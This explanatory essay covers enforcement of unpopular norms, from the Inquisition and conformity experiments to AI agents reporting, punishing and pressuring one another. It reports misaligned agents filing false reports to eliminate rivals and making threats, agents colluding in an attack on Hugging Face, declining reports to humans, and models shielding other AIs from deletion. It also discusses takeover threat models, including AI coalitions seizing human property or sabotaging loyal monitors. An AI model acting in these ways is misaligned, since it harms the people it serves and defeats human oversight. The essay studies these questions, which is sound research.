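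Five believers scattered among 995 disbelievers achieved nothing. But when the believers lived next to each other, they could pressure the same few neighbours, who then pressured their own neighbours. Eventually nearly everyone obeyed and enforced a rule that almost nobody wanted, and the believers could stop enforcing it. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not prevent the rule from spreading.

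If everyone could see everyone else, a few believers had no effect, because each disbeliever could see how rare believers were. The rule spread only once believers made up about a third of the population. The rule also stopped spreading when Centola and colleagues replaced more than 10% of the ties between neighbours with ties to random people. Neighbourhoods then overlapped less, so fewer people faced pressure from several enforcers at once.

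In another version, people who had enforced the rule for long enough came to believe in it, and the rule collapsed. The converts no longer had to prove their sincerity, so they stopped enforcing it, and the people around them stopped obeying.

These results depend especially on the assumption that people can see what their neighbours do but never learn what they think. Centola and colleagues mention a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives in which close contact had the opposite effect. Members admitted to their friends that they broke the dietary rules, which gave members a more accurate idea of how many others did. An unpopular rule is therefore most likely to survive where people cannot safely confide in their friends, and secret denunciation makes confiding dangerous.

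### Praising bad wine and nonsense

Willer and colleagues looked for false enforcement in real people by asking 52 students to rate three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held wine with added vinegar. Each student first saw ratings from four other tasters, simulated by a computer, who all praised A and rated B below the vinegary C. After the student had answered, a sixth taster, also simulated, disagreed with the group and gave A and B the same rating.

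Of the 51 students whose data were kept, 27 rated B below A. The students then graded the other tasters' ability, some in public and some in private. Those who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter below the other tasters in public but above them in private. Those who had not gone along graded the dissenter higher in both cases.

Some of the 27 may not have been conforming. The wines were identical, but 11 students rated B above A, against the group's opinion, so others probably preferred A by chance. Chance preferences would not explain why students treated the dissenter worse in public than in private.

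In another experiment, 76 students evaluated a deliberately nonsensical academic text. Students who believed that a famous Harvard professor had written it still gave it an average of 1.6 out of 4 in private. After seeing four other people praise it, they gave it 2.7. Again, those who gave it high marks graded a lone critic below the others in public but about the same in private.

Willer and colleagues also tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. They told 45 students about a person who had publicly praised the nonsense text. Students guessed that this person's private opinion of the text was 7.7 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic a low grade, and 6.3 if the person had graded everyone equally. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan note in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this argument implies a group will keep enforcing its norms as long as it has insecure members who want to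 appear loyal.

The experiments used strangers, and giving a low grade took no effort and did little harm. People might be less willing to enforce a rule they reject if doing so meant a fight, or more willing if their own safety depended on it. Conformity also had limits. In a small pilot study, students did not go along with simulated tasters who praised the wine with vinegar in it.

### A hundred people in a square

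If people hide their opinions, it is hard to predict what will happen when somebody speaks out. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives an example about a riot that also works for a protest. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before that person will join. A hundred people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and soon all hundred are protesting.

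Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person protests, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, but one produces a hundred protesters and the other only one. The next table adds other crowds.

| Thresholds in the crowd | Number who protest |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 … 99 | 100 |
| Same, but the person with threshold 1 has 2 | 1 |
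| Same, but the person with threshold 1 has 0 | 100 |
| Same, but the person with threshold 50 has 51 | 50 |
| Everyone has threshold 1 | 0 |
| Every threshold is one higher: 1, 2, 3 … 100 | 0 |

For everyone to join, more than n people must have a threshold of n or less, for every n from 0 to 99. In the second crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the protest stops at one person.

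One more dissenter can therefore bring out the whole crowd or change nothing. If one more person in the second crowd were willing to protest without waiting for others, there would be two protesters, and everyone else would follow. But if all the others were waiting for at least twenty people, a second protester would change nothing. An observer cannot easily tell these crowds apart, because both are silent before the protest. The crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1 is also silent, although each person would protest if one other person did.

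The last row shows why people who enforce an unpopular rule try to silence dissent early. If a new penalty makes everyone want one more companion before protesting, nobody will go first, even if no one's opinion has changed. Enforcers could also arrest the first protester before others notice, but once a hundred people are in the square, they would have to arrest many more. The Inquisition's attention to careless remarks makes more sense given that an unpunished remark might have encouraged the next person to speak.

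Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko changed the model so that a person's chance of protesting rises gradually as the number of protesters approaches their threshold. In one version, a person who sees one protester has a 45% chance of joining if their threshold is 2 and a 14% chance if it is 10. Some people therefore join early and fill the gap that stopped the second crowd. A protest can even start without anyone who has a threshold of 0. With this small amount of randomness, the outcome depends less on any one person and more on how much the crowd wants to protest. Enforcers can't rely on stopping a single troublemaker in such a crowd, because another may appear at any time.

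### A single ally

In Asch's later experiments, participants agreed with the majority only about a quarter as often when one actor gave the correct answer as when the actors were unanimous. They also agreed less often when that actor gave a wrong answer different from the majority's, so a dissenter could help participants resist the majority even when wrong.

The timing of dissent matters. Asch's ally spoke before the participant had to answer. In Willer and colleagues' experiments, the dissenter spoke only after the students had publicly committed themselves, and those who had agreed with the group then rated the dissenter lower. Someone who dissents late may therefore face people who have a reason to prove that they meant what they said.

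In another of Asch's variations, the ally answered correctly for several rounds and then joined the majority. Participants' errors quickly rose to nearly the same level as without an ally. A heretic who renounced his beliefs at an auto de fe may have had a similar effect on anyone in the crowd who secretly agreed with him.

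## Whether AI agents punish one another

People punish cheats and dissenters, and some accuse others for their own benefit. Researchers have recently begun to test what AI agents do when they can report, fine or pressure one another.

### Reporting a competitor

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put AI agents in three simulated settings. In the first, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake whose stock could collapse if they took too much. Each setting had rules adapted from real ones, and agents could report one another for breaking them. Under the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

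Ye and Steinhardt made half the agents misaligned by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They trained the other half on good advice and secure code. The misaligned agents broke the rules more often, despite instructions not to, and misused the reports. Among the advertisers and chatbots, a much larger share of the misaligned agents' reports were false. One advertiser reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

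An advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. If 16 agents share 64 votes equally, each gets 4 votes a round, or 8 if half the agents are removed. In the fishery, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt argue that this is because overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the culprit.

This explanation is probably incomplete, because removing a careful fisher would also leave more fish for the others. The simulated lake can supply at most 225 fish a round indefinitely, or about 11 each for 20 agents. Two agents alone could each take 100, the simulation's limit. The misaligned agents may not have worked this out, or may have found an overfisher easier to accuse. In other runs, Ye and Steinhardt used ordinary models and instructed half of them to win at all costs. Those agents made far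 more false reports in the fishery, and most of the fishers were gone within three rounds.

An AI judge decided which reports were false. It missed 20% to 24% of the violations that a more expensive judge found, so some of the "false" reports may have been true. In early trials, the chatbots rarely reported even obvious violations until the researchers added a reminder to consider reporting. Agents may therefore punish less when nothing prompts them to.

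In rare cases, misaligned agents used private messages to threaten competitors or to recruit others to report a third agent. Some fishers threatened to report a competitor to gain leverage.

### Making false reports less useful

Ye and Steinhardt first tried having a small AI model check each report before any agent was removed. This helped in every setting, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. They then tried removing agents that made false reports, which punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies.

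A better method was to give each agent a reliability score. If *v* of an agent's reports have passed the check and *f* have failed, its score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. The system adds up the scores of the agents that report a target, and checks the accusation only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but one that lies often needs other agents to report the same target.

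An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt dealt with this by making each false report count for more than the last. For example, the first might count as 3 failures, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows the score of an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports.

| True and false reports | False reports count once | False reports count triple | Penalty grows each time |
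|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 of each | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With a score of 0.07, an agent acting alone would have to report the same target ten times to trigger a check.

The next table shows how well each system told good agents from bad ones when the bad agents were misaligned through training. A result of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

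| System | Advertisers | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability scores with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters was worse than chance among these chatbots, but it was by far the best system when the bad chatbots had explicit instructions to abuse the reports, because those chatbots lied so often. Growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, which makes them the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face.

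However, an agent with a score of 0.07 could return to 0.67 by rejoining under a new name, unless the platform could recognise it.

### Paying to punish

Reporting was free in these simulations, so they don't show whether agents would give anything up to punish a cheat. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of the public goods game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed punishments and rewards, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members.

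Members of the group with sanctions then received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one token. The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose group with sanctions | Punishments per 100 rewards |
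|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 166 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 |

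The last five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was often that this maximised its own payoff. However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini only once each, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

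Every model used rewards more than punishments, while people did the opposite. The recipient of a reward gains what the giver spends, so the group loses nothing, whereas punishment leaves the group poorer. But it takes fewer tokens to deter free-riding with punishment. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps all 20 tokens ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. The others can cancel this gain by spending 6 tokens on punishing the free-rider, but with rewards they would have to spend 16 tokens on every contributor.

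Models sometimes accept a loss to punish others. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. According to the paper's title, language models "prioritise emotion over cost". The risk of retaliation may deter other models. An agent in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) decided not to punish because it might start "a cycle of retaliation". In the same study, three OpenAI models did not cooperate at all in a game that allowed punishment, but cooperated fully once they could exchange messages.

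### Does punishment make agents cooperate?

Studies published in 2026 disagree. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of nine models. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most and stayed the same in the two that never punished.

One possible reason is that agents punish the wrong targets, as students did in some of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found this in the models it tested, and punishment did not increase their cooperation. Revenge partly explained the students' behaviour but seems not to explain the agents', because being punished in one round hardly affected how much they punished in the next. The models with the strongest tendency to punish generous players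 did so from the first round, before they had any reason for revenge. The paper describes this as a secondary finding that needs replication.

Two other studies found that punishment increased contributions. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished one another at first, then kept contributing more without further punishment. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested a model at ten points as it was trained to work in teams of up to nine agents that all received the same reward. When the agents could punish, they contributed 94% to 97% of their tokens throughout. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and then recovered to only about half.

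In these results, the effect of punishment depends on the model, and perhaps on whether the model punishes the free-riders. They don't support a general claim that punishment keeps AI agents cooperating, or that it fails to.

Whether AI agents punish one another also depends on what a penalty means to them. The tokens in these games buy nothing, and losing them has no consequences once the game ends. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, so a model that tried to maximise its tokens may have been playing the game as its training texts describe it. Ye and Steinhardt did assign goals, such as winning votes, and chose how many agents would be misaligned. Their results show how such agents can misuse a reporting system, but not how often real ones would want to.

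If penalties reduced an agent's computing power or led to its deletion, agents might fear punishment more, but they might also be less willing to punish. In the peer-preservation experiments, models protected other AIs from deletion even when nobody asked them to. Fifteen rounds are also too few to show whether agents would form lasting grudges or alliances, especially since Ye and Steinhardt's agents could see only their five most recent rounds.

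### Giving way to a majority

A group can also influence its members without imposing a penalty. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's experiments for 12 openly available models. Each model answered a question after seeing seven other, scripted participants give the same wrong answer. On average, models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 32% for the people in Asch's experiment.

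The researchers then told each model that it and the other participants belonged to groups. Some groups were real, such as AIs and humans, while others were just called blue and green. In some trials, an eighth participant acted as an ally by giving the correct answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| Majority giving the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
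|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

One ally removed most of the pressure on Asch's participants, but an ally from these models' own group made almost no difference when the rest of the group was wrong. An outsider who gave the right answer made the models more likely to get it wrong. A lone honest AI might therefore have trouble persuading the others in its group, and a human who joined the argument could make matters worse. But these effects were small and mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, which also halved the basic rate of conformity, to 6.7%.

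Other people's opinions can still sway newer models. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a colleague's opinion shifted agents' judgements about a company's accounts in 11 of 12 test settings, including some with GPT-6 models. A reviewer from another firm had as much influence as a colleague, which suggests that the agents were responding to the opinion itself rather than trying to fit in with their team. Giving weight to another opinion may be reasonable when a question has no clear answer.

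*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the activity inside the model and found that some agents that had given in to a majority still represented the premise behind their first answer. They resemble people who hide their real opinions, although the paper cautions that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. If many agents in a group are like this, their agreement may be weaker than it looks.

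*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of the agents in a group a private objection to a policy, and 55% to 65% of agents conformed anyway. But the instructions told the objectors to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so this is weak evidence of what agents would do on their own.

Models also differ in how much disagreement it takes to change an agent's opinion. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its opinion when only a minority disagreed. As in Granovetter's crowds, a few agents with low thresholds could start a change that spreads to the rest.

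### Minorities that overturn a convention

A stubborn minority can change a whole population's behavior. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same name for something. The population settled on a shared name without anyone imposing it, and then kept using it. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, increasing their number until all the others switched.

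To change the name a population used, committed agents had to make up only 2% of it in one case with Llama-3-70B, but 67% in another with Llama-2-70B. The share depended on the model and on which name it already preferred. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B sometimes abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the size of the committed group required becomes more predictable as populations grow.

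A small group of AIs that always followed a convention might therefore get the others to adopt it, whether the convention was safe or harmful. But agreeing on a name is easier than obeying a rule against cheating. Once most agents use a name, each does best to use it too, whereas an agent can often gain by breaking a rule that everyone else follows.

### Refusing to join in

Punishing an AI for wrongdoing usually requires another AI to report it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents could read a message from a teammate that had cheated. Two Claude models never cheated, and they told the user about the teammate's cheating in most of their final reports. Every other model told the user in at most 20% of its reports. Only two agents replied to the teammate, and both urged it to tell its own user.

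Training can also make agents less likely to report problems to humans. Zarov and colleagues placed their agents in three situations that called for such a report. In the first, the agents had a chance to take control from a human committee. None of the 2,400 agents took it, but the share of runs in which any agent raised a concern with an independent inspector fell from 100% early in training to 7% or less. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They always refused, but the share of runs with a report to humans fell from 77% to zero. In the third, at least 99% refused to sign a false safety report. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to under 40%, rose back to 68%, and then fell to 53% by the end of training.

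Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in the agents' training rewarded it, but they did not test this explanation. Agents like these might do little to stop a plot, even though they would not join one.

The pressure to join the cyberattack is close to what a dissenter among AIs might face, but the agents that refused were not penalized. Searches found no 2026 study in which AI agents punished a member for refusing to take part in wrongdoing, though one may exist. Cahyono's colluding agents had little reason to punish a partner that refused, and they rarely accepted work they had been told might be wrong.

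The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how agents treat reluctant members of a group outside a designed experiment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents developed rules for sharing tools, such as asking others to hold off while they worked. Some agents ignored these requests, and others complained.

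Agents also pressured one another. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its promise because the results would help hundreds of others, and it reluctantly agreed. But some agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical." When another agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, a third vetoed the idea as manipulative, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that proposed it accepted the veto.

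At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents using the message board joined in, so the group could easily continue without the few that refused. An agent that warned humans would have been a much greater threat, because humans could have shut the project down. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to warn humans, so the incident doesn't show how the others would have treated one that did.

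## Whether human policing is a good guide to AI behaviour

Experiments have not yet shown how AIs would treat an AI that warned humans about them, so people have to reason from how human groups behave. This comparison can support opposite conclusions. An optimist may expect AIs to need laws among themselves and to punish an AI that robs humans for breaking those laws, while a pessimist may expect AIs that have turned against humans to treat an AI that stays loyal to humans as a heretic.

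### Robbing the old

Matthew Barnett makes the hopeful argument in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024). He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips. If it can own property and earn wages, it can get a job and buy paperclips without having to take over the world. Humans meanwhile live on investments and pensions. The AIs could rob them, but that would weaken the laws that the AIs rely on to make plans and keep the peace. A violent takeover could also fail, and each extra accomplice would make exposure more likely.

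Barnett compares humans in this future with old people today, who own a great deal and could not defend it by force. Seizing their property would be unpopular. AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones arrived, so they would have a reason not to establish a custom of robbing the obsolete.

A commenter, Marcel D, replied that this ignores the collective action problem. If one AI could steal and get away with it, its theft would hardly affect whether the custom survived, so it might as well steal before the others did. Barnett answered that ordinary laws against theft would deal with a lone thief. He said the custom he had in mind would prevent a collective decision to take everything humans own, which no single AI could carry out. As an example, he said that if everyone over 90 lost their savings, people would assume society had decided on it together.

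The answer is fair, but it leaves each AI to decide whether to support the seizure. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all property, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI that owned 1 before the seizure would own 1/(1 − *h*) after it. If the precedent also created a risk *r* that the AI would later lose everything, the seizure would pay whenever

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *h*) > 1,

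which simplifies to *r* < *h*. If humans owned 1% of all property, a risk of just over 1% would be enough to deter the AIs. But if humans owned 90%, the AIs would gain unless the risk was above 90%. Fear of the precedent therefore protects humans best once they own little, and hardly at all while they own nearly everything. In that early period, humans would have to rely on the AIs being too weak to win.

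### Who would be next

The size of the risk *r* depends on what the AIs would conclude from seeing humans robbed. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, expects them to conclude that they could be next. The property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain. Industrial output fell by 80%, although a world war and a civil war must have caused some of the decline.

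AXRP host Daniel Filan challenged this in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Filan argued that an American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but an AI that does valuable work may not see itself in humans who do none. The AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered by imagining weak, medium and strong AIs. The weak ones are useful now but expect stronger AIs to replace them one day. They would then be in the same position as the humans, and would regret having helped to make it acceptable to take property from those who produce nothing.

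Filan pointed out that this works if AIs keep improving and every AI expects to become obsolete. Developers might instead upgrade old AIs to keep them useful. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, and Filan replied that an AI is probably much easier to change than a brain.

The custom of protecting predecessors could also fail if progress stops. The last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, so it would lose nothing by robbing the generation before. That generation could foresee this, and would gain nothing by protecting its own predecessors. If everyone knew when progress would end, the same reasoning could remove the protection of every earlier generation, including humans. The custom is more secure if no AI can tell whether it belongs to the last generation. Some AIs might not fear obsolescence, however. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would be content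 to hand its wealth to a better AI that also wanted them.

### A city ruled by mice

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* replies that AIs could protect one another's property without protecting ours, and compares this to a farmer who takes a hen's eggs. It also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require humans to obey the mice on all big decisions. The mice decide by running across a board with the options written on it. The supplement predicts that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, even if nobody could say on what day or how they would take it. Superintelligences under human law would be in much the same position as those humans.

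Barnett had already answered a similar objection from a commenter who pointed to factory farming, arguing that animals don't share a legal system or culture with us and cannot make contracts, whereas AIs would inherit human laws and customs. Barnett also argued that if people robbed animals only because animals are weak, they would rob pensioners and small countries too. Assadi adds an argument from the researcher Katja Grace. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, and Grace thinks we don't trade with them mainly because we cannot talk to them.

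These replies show an important difference from the mouse city, whose humans never needed the mice. The first capable AIs will have worked for people and used their courts and banks. But a shared language doesn't guarantee fair treatment. The supplement points out that until fairly recently, people often did not respect the property of humans from other cultures, even though they could talk to them.

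The history of conquest supports both sides. Assadi notes that the British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands. He thinks removing the Cherokee was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. Under his argument about precedent, the removal should have made settlers fear for their own farms, but it does not seem to have done so. In Tasmania, British settlers took everything. Assadi thinks AIs would be most likely to do the same if they formed a powerful, clearly separate society that suddenly encountered ours, and less likely if many kinds of AI gradually joined mixed organisations.

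The Portuguese Inquisition shows that expropriation can continue even when it harms the economy. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes the historian Pieter Emmer's account of how the Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants could not recover it, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Trade suffered, much as Barnett and Assadi would expect, but the Inquisition lasted from 1536 to 1821.

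### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein rely on AIs gaining more from trade with humans than from attacking them. Under current law, companies own their AIs and can delete any that turn out to be misaligned. An AI that expects deletion has little to lose by attacking first, and humans who expect an attack have a reason to delete it sooner. The payoffs, with humans first and AIs second, form a prisoner's dilemma:

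| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A treaty against attacking would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, and trade can continue as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

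This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose lasting trade is worth *T* in total, and the chance that the other side will attack at the start is *q*. Trading is then worth *T*(1 − *q*) and attacking is worth 5,000 − 4,000*q*. The table shows how high *q* can be before attacking becomes the better choice.

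| Total value of trade | Trading is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

Peace is therefore fragile unless trade is much better than war. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous. They also argue that granting AIs legal rights would show them that humans intend to trade.

The calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end for some other reason. If that chance were one in a thousand after every trade, the expected total would be only 3,000, and attacking would be better. But with billions of trades a year, the chance per trade should be far smaller.

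Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that hiring someone less capable can be profitable if your own time is valuable. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and could inspect a data centre in one hour, while a human would take ten. The AI makes more money if it spends that hour on research and pays the human less than $100 an hour to do the inspection.

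A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* objected that AIs can be copied almost for free. If a specialised copy could inspect the data centre for $5 worth of computing, the AI would pay a human at most 50 cents an hour. Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if human labour loses its value to AIs, and that AIs might also want the energy humans need to live. They hope that shortages of computing power will keep AIs too busy to do everything themselves. Such shortages could last for some time, but AIs would have a strong incentive to end them.

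The plan also depends on how powerful the AIs are. An AI that could defeat humanity at almost no risk would have little reason to trade, and one that humans could easily control would not need an incentive. Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs between these extremes. Because an AI could use its wealth to become more powerful, they suggest forbidding AIs from buying weapons or from improving themselves without human oversight. A fine would deter an AI only if it had property to lose, which is another reason they give for granting AIs rights.

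None of this requires AIs to police one another. The model treats all AIs as a single player, and human courts enforce the contracts. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on humans having useful skills, but it does depend on AIs fearing what other AIs will do to them. Either condition could hold without the other.

### A market for theft

The economist Henry Thompson assumes less about AIs' good behaviour in a model he first published in 2025. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc and doesn't care about the humans who produce it. No government is strong enough to punish it, but equally strong superintelligences control the neighbouring areas, and people can move. They leave if the local superintelligence takes all their zinc, but stay if it takes only some, which Thompson calls skimming.

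Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have fled, and *T* what it can skim every year. It values next year's zinc at a fraction *δ* of this year's. Skimming is then at least as good as taking everything if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose it could either rob everyone, taking 100 tonnes at once and 10 a year afterwards, or skim 40 a year indefinitely. It would skim if *δ* were at least 67%. If fewer people could leave, so that it could still take 30 tonnes a year after robbing everyone, it would skim only if *δ* were at least 86%. If it could still take 40, it would rob everyone however patient it was.

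In this model, rivals give people somewhere better to go rather than punishing the thief. The theft never stops, because skimming always brings in more than paying for zinc would. This future is much less comfortable than Barnett's, but it doesn't require superintelligences to think that robbing humans is wrong.

Thompson argues that even if the superintelligences colluded or people had nowhere to go, a patient ruler would tax humans instead of ruining them, since ruined people produce less. Even a superintelligence with only one chance to take anything might pay in advance if humans threatened to produce only what they needed for themselves. He concludes that humans would lose everything only if they could not punish theft, could not flee and faced an impatient superintelligence.

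That conclusion assumes that nothing could profitably replace the humans. If machines on the same land could produce 60 tonnes a year, a superintelligence that could take only 40 from humans would do better to seize the land and install the machines. Patience would then make things worse for the humans, because a patient superintelligence would be more willing to pay for the machines. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, relies on comparative advantage to argue that humans would remain worth keeping.

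### The loyal AI as heretic

The argument for worry assumes that some AIs already have a plan against humans. An AI that stayed loyal to humans would threaten that plan, and human groups have often punished members who posed this kind of threat. Gangs kill informers, and churches have burned heretics. Since punishment can stabilise any rule, it could stabilise a rule among AIs against helping humans.

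A potential defector compares what it would get from each side, so a threat or a larger share of the winnings might keep it in the plot. An AI loyal to people would instead be a dissenter, and it might report the plot because it cared about them, even if it expected the other AIs to destroy it.

The plotters could treat such an AI as a heretic only if they were acting together, since AIs that harm humans independently have no shared plan to betray. They would also have to discover its loyalty and be able to hurt it without alerting humans. Like the villagers, they would face a free-rider problem over who takes the risk of punishing it.

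Punishing an informer would also come too late if one report is enough to stop a plot, as in Drexler's schemes and in a similar proposal that Ryan Greenblatt made in a comment on Barnett's essay. The plotters would have to threaten potential informers beforehand, but this would reveal the plot to them, so keeping them ignorant would often work better.

Human groups punish dissenters partly because they have no more direct way to deal with them. Inquisitors could not read or rewrite people's beliefs, so they tried to make people afraid to hold forbidden ones. A coalition of AIs might be able to inspect a recruit's mind before telling it anything, and exclude it if it seemed loyal to humans. If the coalition controlled the computers used for training, it could retrain a loyal AI, or delete it and give its work to a copy of a reliable member. These methods would be as bad for humans as punishment,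 but they would work even on an AI that feared nothing.

Punishment would still be useful if inspection were unreliable. Suppose ten recruits are secretly loyal to humans, and inspection has an independent 90% chance of exposing each one. The chance that at least one gets into the coalition is then 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If inspection had a 99% chance of exposing each one, this would fall to about 10%. In a coalition that could not be sure of its members, AIs with private doubts might even denounce others to prove their own loyalty, as people do when they enforce a rule they privately disagree with. Perfect inspection would expose those doubts anyway, so pretending would be pointless.

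While humans still control the computers, plotters probably couldn't retrain or delete one another. They could withhold information from a loyal AI, spoil its work or accuse it of malfunctioning. If nine monitoring AIs reported that the tenth was unreliable, the company running them might well replace it, carrying out the punishment for the plotters. Misaligned agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations also filed false reports, though not to protect a plot. A company should therefore be careful about removing a monitor because other monitors disagree with it.

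AIs would thus be most likely to punish a loyal AI the way people punish heretics during a period when AIs could secretly hurt one another but not yet read or change one another's minds. That period could last for years, or it could pass too quickly for such customs to form.

### Where people and AIs differ

The hopeful and fearful arguments both assume that enforcement would work among AIs roughly as it does among people. The table compares the conditions that enforcement depends on.

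| Condition | Does the comparison with people hold? |
|---|---|
| Others can detect breaches | Holds for recorded actions; unknown for hidden aims |
| Members fear losing something | Unknown |
| Members have comparable power | May hold between AIs; fails between humans and a far stronger AI |
| Members have separate interests | Holds for AIs with different goals; fails for copies that share one |
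| Members can leave | Mostly fails for AIs today; unknown later |
| Members agree on who belongs | Unknown |

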